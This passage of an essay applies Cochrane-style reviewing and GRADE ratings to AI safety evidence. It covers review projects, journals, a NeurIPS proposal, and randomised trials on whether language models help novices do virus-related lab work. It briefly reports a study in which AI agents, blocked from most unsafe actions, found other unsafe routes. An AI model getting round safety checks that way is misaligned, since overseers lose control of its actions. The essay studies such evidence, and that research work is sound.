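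Neither of its questions covers whether the remedies work, an omission common in the field's systematic reviews. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers 112 studies relevant to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) analysed 85 papers in full and found that the field consists largely of new methods and proposals for how to think about the problem. Reviewers can't average proposals, and even where there are measurements, they may not be comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not give a pooled estimate because the studies used different benchmarks, assumed different attackers and judged the answers differently.

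### Evidence gap maps

An evidence gap map is a grid that shows where studies exist. Each row is a policy or treatment, each column is an outcome, and each cell shows the studies that connect the two. Funders can use the empty cells to see where research is missing, and crowded cells may have enough studies for a systematic review. The World Health Organization and UNICEF produce such maps. The maps are faster to make than systematic reviews because the mapmakers don't have to work out what the studies jointly show.

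People interested in AI safety have discussed making an evidence map, and the proposal included a mock-up. Its rows were policies such as taxes, research funding and treaties, and its columns were data, algorithms and computing power. The ratings in the cells were invented for illustration. One reader liked the idea but replied that a map needs outcomes people agree on, and wasn't sure what those would be in AI safety. The mock-up illustrates this problem. Data, algorithms and computing power drive AI progress, so the map would show which policies speed AI up or slow it down, but not which ones make it safer.

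A narrower map looks feasible now. Its rows could come from the existing database of proposed safeguards, and its columns could be outcomes such as successful jailbreaks or refusals of harmless requests. It would also show how many studies exist on each of the gaps that Bengio and colleagues describe in prose in the International AI Safety Report. They write, for example, that systematic tests of how reliably AI agents work are limited, and that there is little evidence on whether agents might collude or fail together.

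### Two attempts to use GRADE

The closest thing to a Cochrane review of an AI safety question may be *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at universities in Britain, Brazil and Hungary. It examines how well people can keep AI agents safe by writing formal rules, checking the agents' plans against them and blocking actions that break them. The reviewers included 38 studies, judged the risk of bias in each and used GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence for nine main claims. They rated it very low for seven, each of which rested on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

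One of the studies shows why such a review is useful. A safeguard blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A company that reported only the 94% would badly mislead its readers. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential finding in their review, but they also say that it comes from a single study and needs to be replicated.

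They did the review in ten days in May 2026. One person screened the studies, although three authors later screened the results of a repeat search and agreed well with one another. They fixed their protocol before searching but did not register it. They also chose not to record who funded the studies, saying that they were reviewing technical content and not its origins. That was a mistake, because readers can't check whether company-funded studies came out more favourably, as such studies do in medicine.

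*Not Every Input Needs Everything*, the November 2026 review of routing by four researchers at RMIT University, explains more fully how to adapt GRADE to benchmark studies, though it isn't about safety. Routing means deciding which part of a model, which model or which agent should handle an input, for example by sending easy questions to a cheap model. The review included 2,289 studies. Language models did much of the sorting, and the researchers checked samples.

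They first had to choose a starting level. In medicine, randomised trials start at high and observational studies start at low. Benchmark studies fit neither category, because researchers control the conditions, as in an experiment, but also choose which rival methods to test against. In the methods section, descriptive findings start at high and comparisons between methods start at low. The caption above the final ratings contradicts this, stating that every rating starts at high and loses one level for each serious concern.

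| Finding | Main concerns | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Most systems pick specific options outright instead of blending several | Indirectness | Moderate |
| Inside a model, blending methods report better quality more often than the standard method, and computing savings less often | Risk of bias; indirectness | Low |
| The same pattern holds for routing between whole models | Risk of bias; indirectness; imprecision | Very low |
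| Language models that direct other agents report computing savings less often than automatically designed workflows | Risk of bias; indirectness; imprecision | Very low |
| Across all families of methods, quality gains and computing savings trade off | Risk of bias; inconsistency; selective reporting | Very low |

The ratings appear to follow the caption. The comparison inside a model has two main concerns, which would lower its rating from high to low. If it had started at low, it would have ended at very low. A grading body would have to decide on a starting level before its first review, because that choice alone can change the rating a government sees.

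The reviewers rated no comparison above low, mainly because of baselines chosen by the researchers under review, risk of bias and selective reporting. They couldn't average the effect sizes, so they counted how many papers reported an improvement. They judged 38% of the papers' comparisons to be at high risk of bias. The true share may be higher, because the overall bias judgement left out two common problems. Three-quarters of the papers did not report repeated runs, and 95% of the papers built on pretrained language models did not address whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.

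The routing review also gives a reason to doubt that peer-reviewed papers are a safer sample. Papers from a named journal or conference claimed better quality in 78.8% of cases, compared with 73.5% for preprints, and the difference remained after the reviewers adjusted for subject and year. A preference for positive results among journals and conferences would produce this difference. Leaving out preprints, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly did, could therefore make remedies look better than they are.

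### The Alignment Journal

A lot of alignment research appears only as preprints or forum posts. The Alignment Journal aims to give this work expert review. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the journal has begun inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

Philanthropists pay for the journal. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is covering the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has added support. NTT Research, part of a Japanese telecoms group, contributes in kind. One of the organisers has said that the risk of bias from taking AI companies' money would outweigh the benefit, but that the journal might consider personal donations from those companies' employees.

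The journal's eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, and seven advisers help with strategy. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who originated a widely used method of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Another adviser, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, works on safety at OpenAI. Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor, leads a team at Google DeepMind. Cochrane wouldn't let someone with his job edit a review in which DeepMind had a stake. The journal has a better arrangement for complaints than Cochrane had in 2018, because an adviser can act as ombudsman for complaints against the editors.

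*An alignment journal features and policies* describes the journal's plans for peer review. The organisers expect to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, with higher pay for thorough, fast reviews. On one possible scale, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the "reviewer abstract". This public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats would give readers much more information than acceptance alone. Reviewers stay anonymous during the process, and the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper.

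If authors object to a reviewer abstract and can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper, and nothing is published. The organisers hope this will be rare, but authors have the most reason to withdraw when the abstract is most damaging. A grading body could not give developers the same power over its ratings.

The journal also has a narrow scope, covering mainly theory. Its editors will usually reject benchmark papers and capability tests unless they include a conceptual advance. The editors don't yet plan to publish replications of experiments, but they welcome impossibility proofs and refutations of published results, which other venues may be slow to publish. The journal could greatly improve the quality of alignment theory, but it wouldn't check most of the safety tests that governments rely on.

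### The Unjournal

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, mainly in economics and policy, and publishes their evaluations. The research it has evaluated includes a survey of experts on safety practices for advanced AI and a forecasting tournament on existential risk.

In April 2026 The Unjournal's team opened a discussion, *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation*, about what to do next (The Unjournal, 2026). They wrote that they had tracked AI as a priority for more than a year without settling on a clear strategy, and that decisions about grants made the question urgent. One of their questions was whether to take on more technical safety research without duplicating the Alignment Journal. Given what that journal turns away, there should be plenty left to evaluate, but finding people with the right expertise quickly looks harder.

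The Unjournal's own example shows that paying reviewers and skipping journal submission doesn't guarantee a timely answer. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, might be near an "effective limit". He had estimated his figures from charts with numbers missing from their axes. The Unjournal considered itself well placed to check his reasoning. Six months later nobody had published an independent check of his calculations, newer research had changed what was known, and the team was asking whether an evaluation was still worthwhile.

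The Unjournal is also working on how to choose questions. David Reinstein describes an early prototype, part of its Pivotal Questions project, that collects forum posters' statements about what would change their minds. Cochrane's thematic groups do similar work when they decide which topics deserve a review. A list of disputed questions that evidence could settle would be a good starting point for AI safety.

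### Should NeurIPS lead?

Bommasani wants the NeurIPS conference to lead in building scientific consensus on AI policy, and suggests three trials. A standing group could work on consensus year-round. The conference could run a one-year special track for papers such as meta-analyses of conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates and survey researchers before and after the event. He would start with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and which measurements should decide whether a law applies to a company.

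NeurIPS has the reach, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024 and over 25,000 submitted papers in 2025. Bommasani also answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by noting that climate scientists once did too. But he wrote before the United Nations created its AI panel, which claims to represent a broad consensus, so the gap he describes has since narrowed.

The field's low regard for reviews is a serious obstacle. Bommasani concedes that AI researchers give surveys and meta-analyses less prestige than new findings, and that the NeurIPS call for papers doesn't mention them. A one-year track would give young researchers little reason to spend months on a review, though a permanent one with its own awards might give them more reason to. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research already invites surveys and gives prizes for the best ones.

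The conference's ties to industry are a bigger problem. Bommasani points to the large number of attendees from companies, the make-up of the leadership and an "extensive funding dependence" on the AI industry. He thinks NeurIPS can manage these ties much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. The comparison is weak because the conference can replace a reviewer who has a conflict, but it can't replace itself when its sponsors have a stake in the outcome. On most questions about frontier models, NeurIPS would probably break Cochrane's ban on industry money for editorial groups.

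Consensus is also a poor substitute for grading. Bommasani reports a criticism that the UN's climate panel plays down extreme outcomes because it seeks agreement, and he notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A grading body could rate the evidence on such a risk as very low and still describe how bad the outcome might be.

A conference could do something more modest by checking whether authors' claims match their results. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined claims that one model is better than the rest, using up to 20 leading models from each of ten public leaderboards and comparing them in pairs. He applied three tests to the model with the better average:

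- It should win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead should be more than a fifth of the typical variation in that lead from task to task.
- Its lead should survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

In more than half of the comparisons, the leading model failed at least one test. Using three tests makes at least one failure more likely, and Oh doesn't insist that a model pass all three. He wants conferences to issue guidelines so that authors describe narrow wins as narrow. Such guidelines would require no new experiments or agreement on AI policy, so NeurIPS could issue them even with its industry ties.

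### The parts of Cochrane's work that are still missing

| Project | What it brings together | What it judges | Who pays or hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers | Which risks and remedies each paper covers | Authors at two universities |
| Dantas and colleagues | 38 studies of AI agents | Bias in each study and certainty of nine claims | Authors at four universities |
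| *Not Every Input Needs Everything* | 2,289 studies of routing | Bias in each study and certainty of the main findings | Authors at RMIT University |
| Evidence gap map | Studies sorted by policy and outcome | Strength of evidence in each cell | Still a proposal |
| Alignment Journal | Nothing as a rule, though it accepts deep syntheses | Individual papers, mostly theory | Philanthropic funds |
| Unjournal | Nothing as a rule | Individual works, mostly economics and policy | Grants |
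| NeurIPS proposal | Reviews and experts' opinions | Agreement among experts | A conference that depends on industry money |

These projects show that AI researchers can already publish a search, apply inclusion rules, check studies for bias and use GRADE, but they do so once and then stop. Dantas and colleagues, for example, searched again up to 30 August 2026 and found four more relevant studies, but did not apply their protocol to them or add them to the review. No project in the table is a living review of a safety question, and none is known to limit the share of authors with company ties, as Cochrane does.

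None of them regularly asks developers for unpublished data either. Dantas and colleagues took their data from papers and the accessible material that came with them.

System cards are the largest gap, because they contain much of the evidence about frontier models and no journal has to approve them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. If people graded a model's answers, for instance, the developer should at least state their qualifications and employers, and for full compliance also how many graders there were and how it recruited them. If another model graded the answers, the developer should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or a different model. Outsiders could use this standard to score system cards for openness. But a developer could get a perfect score by reporting every detail of a badly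 designed test, so someone would still have to judge the test itself.

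## A trial application: whether language models help novices in the laboratory

Cochrane's methods work best on questions that compare two groups. One important question of that kind in AI safety is whether large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, help untrained people do laboratory work that could produce a dangerous virus. The people are novices, the treatment is access to a model, the comparison is the internet alone, and the outcome is whether they complete the work. Researchers have already run randomised trials, so reviewers wouldn't have to invent a starting level for GRADE, as the routing review did.

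### The largest trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate filters that normally stop dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

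The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a lesson in using AI, but no scientific instruction. They attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

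Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, summarizes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which gives the share of each group that succeeded.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
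| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The team's preset main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. There were only nine successes in total, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

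Because so few people finished, the team then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. (The interval for the main outcome also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) This estimate uses more of the data and suggests that AI probably helps a little. But the team did this analysis only after seeing the low completion rates, so a Cochrane-style reviewer would report it separately and keep 0.79 as the main result.

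The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reached the last step of a task had also passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can be counted many times. The result for growing cells is more persuasive. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and the difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

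The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial, along with two non-profit funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Staff at six AI companies helped design or run it. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, so under Cochrane's rules the study would probably count as industry-supported rather than industry-controlled. But an advisory board had to authorise publication, partly because of the security risks, and the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on it. Nothing suggests that either interfered, though a reviewer should still ask whether the board could have blocked an embarrassing result.

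### What developers and others have measured

Developers usually report their own uplift studies in system cards or on their websites. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one uplift trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The count must have been narrow, because Hong and colleagues cite a study with human participants that OpenAI published in January 2024.

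Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 tested planning and involved no laboratory work. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude got "much higher scores" and made far fewer critical errors.

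Anthropic had also run a small laboratory test in 2024, with eight people and basic tasks. It found no evidence that Claude helped, but the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which limited how much difference the test could show between the groups.

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview helped people write virology protocols. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card, Mythos Preview users made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for users of Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5. These figures compare models with one another, so they don't show how much any model helps compared with the internet. Oddly, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor, though chance could easily explain this if the groups were small.

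Two other teams outside the big developers have studied novices. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Los Alamos, an American government laboratory, gave ten employees a routine genetic engineering task. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested 57 novices on computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

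| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome | Who funded or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Several mid-2025 models and internet, against internet | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices in a laboratory | ChatGPT o1 and internet, against internet | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 finished at the first attempt | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
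| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 people in a laboratory | Claude, against internet | No evidence of a benefit; reported in words | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 writing plans | Claude without safeguards and internet, against internet | "Much higher scores" with Claude | Anthropic |
| *Section 2*, on Claude Mythos Preview | People writing virology protocols | Newer model, against two older ones | 4.3 critical errors against 6.6 and 5.6 | Anthropic |
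| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at computers | Several models and internet, against internet | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) | Scale AI and SecureBio |

### What a reviewer could pool

Only the trial by Hong and colleagues and the one at Los Alamos counted how many novices completed laboratory work and published the numbers. A reviewer could pool the two results in the usual way, weighting each by its precision, which would give a risk ratio of 1.20 with an interval from 0.42 to 3.45.

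This average would be misleading. The Los Alamos pilot had 6% of the participants but would get 31% of the weight, because precision here depends mainly on the number of successes and the larger trial had only nine. Its ten participants would turn a result slightly against AI into one slightly in its favour. Staff at Los Alamos also helped participants who got stuck, and the task was much easier. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that one person without AI succeeded at the first attempt and one more at the second, but they give the total as three of five. A sensible reviewer would describe the two studies separately and ask Los Alamos about the discrepancy.

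The other studies measured different things. Scores for written plans and accuracy on a set of questions can't be averaged with the share of people who produced a virus. Anthropic's 2024 pilot did measure laboratory work, but its published account omits how many people succeeded in each group.

The computer study shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models as Hong and colleagues, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, yet found a fourfold benefit. The two results are compatible if AI is good at answering biology questions but much less good at teaching people to do laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The computer study also has weaker methods. Ten of its participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed rather than random order, and a few participants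 found some of the test questions online.

A proper search would look for several missing pieces:

- Hong and colleagues cite laboratory work by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose results a reviewer would need in full.
- The trials mostly involved beginners, so they show little about what AI would do for someone with a science degree and some laboratory training.
- Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of a model released in 2026.
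- Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory, so their trial can't show whether novices could obtain these themselves.

### How the evidence would score

The ratings below illustrate how a reviewer could use GRADE to assess the main result from Hong and colleagues' trial. Another reviewer might choose different ratings.

| Reason to lower the rating | Judgement | Levels lost |
|---|---|---|
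| Risk of bias | Random assignment and blind assessment; participants knew their group; the team changed one success threshold after the trial but before learning who was in which group | 0 |
| Imprecision | Nine successes, and an interval from a quarter of the rate without AI to more than two and a half times it | 2 |
| Inconsistency | Only one trial of a useful size | 0 |
| Indirectness | None, if the question is about mid-2025 models and these tasks | 0 |
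| Publication bias | Possible, since developers report some results only in words, but hard to judge | 0 |

The evidence would start with a rating of high and end at low. For a government that wants to know whether today's models would help in a real attempt to make a weapon, the rating would drop at least one more level for indirectness, to very low. The review should publish both ratings, because someone who sees only the first could apply it to the wrong question.

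### Why this isn't a finding of no effect

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory work. Shortening this to "AI doesn't help amateurs make viruses" would misstate the data. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the interval for the main outcome is compatible with anything from 16 to 172 successes with AI. That range includes no help as well as a great deal of help, which is the harmful result in this field.

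The trial was also likely to miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. To show that AI makes no important difference, researchers would need a narrow interval around 1, such as 0.9 to 1.1.

One of Cochrane's own reviews was misread in this way. *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (2023) covered trials of masks, among other measures, and many commentators claimed it had shown that masks don't work. Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called this "an inaccurate and misleading interpretation" and said the results were inconclusive (*Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'*, 2023).

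She also explained that the review had assessed programmes to promote mask wearing rather than masks themselves. In the most heavily weighted trial, 42.3% of people in the group encouraged to wear masks did so, compared with 13.3% in the other group. The groups differed by only 29 percentage points, so even if masks worked well, the trial could have detected only a fraction of their effect.

Hong and colleagues likewise tested the effect of access to AI, which participants used very unevenly. Some hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to analyse. But the heavier users did no better at growing cells, so low use may not explain the weak result. Getting good help from a model may take skill, and the trial can't show what a determined person with that skill could achieve.

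Soares-Weiser apologised for a sentence in the review's plain-language summary. In it, the authors said they were "uncertain whether wearing masks" helped, which suggested that they had tested mask wearing itself. She asked them to change the summary and the abstract, but in June 2024 Cochrane stopped seeking the changes, saying they would not affect the scientific integrity of the content. The editors explained the decision in a comment on the review. This was a poor outcome, because a summary can mislead people even when the underlying science is sound, and few of them will read an editor's comment.

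A body that graded the laboratory trial could prevent some of this by stating the uncertainty in the first sentence of its summary. For example, it could write that nobody knows whether the AI models of mid-2025 helped novices with this work, and that the trial can't rule out that they more than doubled the number who succeeded. Journalists could still misreport the trial if they ignored that sentence.

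### Would a low rating delay action?

One fear is that governments will treat a low rating as an excuse to wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes a precedent on almost the same subject. In 2024 the California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed a state AI safety bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" involving mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Had the laboratory trial existed then, opponents of the bill could have quoted its result of 5.2% against 6.6%.

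The usual reply is that rating evidence and deciding what to do are separate steps. GRADE has a separate framework for decisions, which covers costs, fairness and feasibility as well as the certainty of the evidence. A decision-maker can reasonably act on weak evidence if the possible harm is large and the precaution imposes little burden.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections as a precaution, months before the results of the laboratory trial came out. The protections block a narrow class of dangerous answers, so they have little effect on most users. Refusing all questions about biology would hinder students and researchers much more and would need stronger evidence.

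Anthropic has since gone further without a conclusive trial. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it treats the more capable model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judges that the model falls short of the threshold for novel ones, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. An outside assessment of a later version, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges the company to do more tests with human participants and to have independent risk assessments. Treating the model as capable is a good way to use weak evidence, since Anthropic can keep its protections in place while researchers look for better evidence.

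*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes rules that limit what developers may do with their systems from rules about the process they must follow, such as requirements to test and report. The paper accepts that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind, but argues that it is also a reason to adopt the second kind now, because testing and reporting produce the missing evidence. On this view, a low rating for the laboratory trial would support requiring developers to register uplift studies in advance and publish all the results.

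However, the paper understates the cost. It describes the burden of rules about process as usually light, which is true of a registration form, but participants in the laboratory trial spent roughly 22,600 paid hours on it, not counting the staff, laboratory or materials. Requiring a trial like this for every new model would be expensive and would probably delay releases.

The reply also depends on politicians keeping the two steps separate, and the mask review shows that reviewers have little control over that. The best a grading body can do is publish each low rating with a description of the study that could raise it. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 350 people in each group, or 700 in total, by the method Hong and colleagues used to plan their sample. If a minister then cited the rating as a reason to wait, critics could ask why the government wasn't paying for that trial.

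### Keeping up with new models

The models in the trial were out of date before the results appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and the team gave the AI group access to both. The last session was on 22 August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026, and its reference list includes documents on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, none of which the participants had used.

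A conventional review would add to the delay. If its last search found the trial on the day it appeared, and the review then took 36 weeks to publish, as the Alzheimer's team's did, it would come out at the end of October 2026, 14 months after the trial's last session.

A living review could remove most of this second delay. Reviewers could search every month and add a new trial within weeks, which would be manageable with so few studies on this question. But the shortage of trials is a much bigger obstacle for this question than the speed of reviewing. The experiment took eight weeks, and analysing and writing it up took almost six months.

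A higher score on a quicker, computer-based test is a reason to repeat the laboratory trial, but it can't replace a trial. *Section 2* reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a virology problem-solving test, compared with 0.483 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.221 for human experts. That suggests the newer model knows more, but the models in the laboratory trial also did very well on tests of this kind, and their users still struggled.

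The protocol for a living review could at least limit each rating to the models tested and lower it by one level for indirectness once developers release clearly more capable ones. Readers would then see that the evidence had weakened with age, instead of taking an old "low" or "moderate" rating as current.

Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial. A permanent trial would be even better, one that added new models as developers released them and kept recruiting participants to both groups. The team couldn't reuse the internet-only results from 2025, because people's skills and the internet will have changed. Novices who have never relied on AI will also become harder to find, and at some point "internet without AI" may stop being a realistic comparison.

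Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that researchers should pursue statistical power at all. They argue that people vary too much and that the outcome is too hard to measure, so studies should describe in detail how AI helps or misleads its users. Small, fast studies can produce such descriptions, which are useful. But the descriptions can't show how many more people would succeed with AI, which a government needs to know when it weighs the risk against the drawbacks of restrictions. The trial by Hong and colleagues also shows that a large study can collect both kinds of information.

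### Reviewing with AI

AI tools could speed up the reviewing itself. In 2025 Cochrane and three other organisations that set standards for evidence synthesis published a joint position on using them. According to HIFA's *Joint statement on responsible use of artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis* (2026), the other three are the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, and the first principle is that human reviewers remain responsible for the review. Under the position, as described by Flemyng (2025), review authors must justify their use of AI and show that it doesn't undermine the reliability of the conclusions. They should also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include, how biased a study is, or what GRADE rating to give.

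These rules are sensible, but authors still have to find out whether a given tool is good enough. Guidance from March 2026, which Cochrane reproduces in part, helps a little by sorting the uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable to not acceptable. For example, reviewers may use an AI search agent to get a first sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. If AI drafts a protocol, a person has to check it.

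Cochrane is also running an experiment with AI tools for reviews. It received 48 proposals from developers and chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. It plans to compare the chosen tools with the usual work of two human reviewers across about 15 review updates. Gerald Gartlehner, one of the four trustees who resigned in 2018, leads the study. The protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, covers three tasks: screening titles and abstracts, screening full papers, and extracting data. The team will measure accuracy, time, and how much the errors matter. It can add or drop tools without restarting the study, which is useful because these products change every few months.

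Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) published the protocol in a journal as *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. Cochrane had planned interim analyses for mid-2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet. Until they appear, it would be premature to assume that these tools match two careful people.

Even if they do, they would save little time on the laboratory question, because there are few relevant studies to screen. The slow work would be getting unpublished results from developers, asking Los Alamos about its numbers, and deciding how far a trial with students applies to someone who wants to cause harm. None of the three tasks in Cochrane's experiment covers that work.

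AI safety reviewers could also find themselves using Claude to judge the evidence about Claude, because many AI tools run on models from the large developers. This kind of conflict is rare in medicine. Declaring it would inform readers but wouldn't remove it. A grading body could let AI help with searching and screening, check a sample of the records the AI rejected, and leave judgements about bias and certainty to people.

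## Who could grade results that frontier developers produce

A grading body that relies on people to judge bias and certainty must find graders who don't depend on the companies whose results they grade. It must also get access to those results. Developers hold nearly all the records about their own models, though they write only a minority of published safety research.

### How much of the evidence comes from developers

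*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies produced 383 of them, or about a third. Their share rises to about 36% if each institution gets credit only for its own authors. The sample leaves out every other university, so the companies' share of the whole field is almost certainly smaller.

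Frontier developers' share of AI safety research could be much smaller under a broader definition of the field. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The ten companies with the most articles account for 1,787, or roughly 3%, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. The definition of AI safety must be wide, because the ten include Robert Bosch, which is best known for car parts and power tools.

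Staff estimates also put developers in the minority. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 645 full-time jobs in technical AI safety, of which 90 (14%) are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. These figures are rough because the author estimated them largely from organisations' websites and counted one group, Apart Research, twice. Commenters objected that the list misses many academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. Including them would lower the developers' share.

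These numbers understate developers' influence. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Citations measure attention rather than quality, but a reviewer who started with the best-known papers would read a lot of company research.

None of these counts settles how much of the evidence about a particular model comes from its developer. Strauss and colleagues deliberately left out system cards, which contain many of the results that governments rely on. They also list records that only developers hold:

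- logs of how people use a model and how it responds
- internal reports of safety incidents
- the data and methods that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour
- results of internal tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that outside assessors usually can't see a company's internal processes, its governance, or the AI systems it uses only in-house. Its authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

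A grading body could therefore review a published training method without any company's help, provided that outsiders had tested it on models they could run themselves. It would need the developer's help to review a claim that the developer's newest model refuses 94% of harmful requests. Questions about harm to ordinary users are especially hard. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of universities', dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. They blame commercial incentives and poor access to data. But the universities' figure is also low, so academics may simply have preferred other subjects.

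### Applying Cochrane's rule to six authors

Suppose six people want to review whether a training method makes models from several developers harder to jailbreak. Under Cochrane's rules, at least four of them, including the first and last authors, must have no relevant financial conflict. The other two may have conflicts of the kinds Cochrane permits. Cochrane reworded its policy in 2025 but kept these rules.

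If the team registers its title on 1 November 2026, the look-back period starts on 1 November 2023. The table shows how the rules apply to people who might want to join.

| Possible author | Result |
|---|---|
| Current employee of a frontier developer | Can't be an author |
| Researcher who left OpenAI in March 2024 | Can't be an author |
| Researcher who left OpenAI in September 2023 and has no shares or other ties | Can be first or last author |
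| Professor with a research grant from Google | Can fill one of the two conflicted places |
| Freelancer whom Anthropic paid last year to test its safeguards | Can fill one of the two conflicted places |
| Statistician whose university gets Google money that she can't use or control | Must declare it, but has no conflict |
| Owner of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company | Unclear: a conflicted place, or no place at all |
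| Evaluator who used a developer's models free of charge | Unclear |
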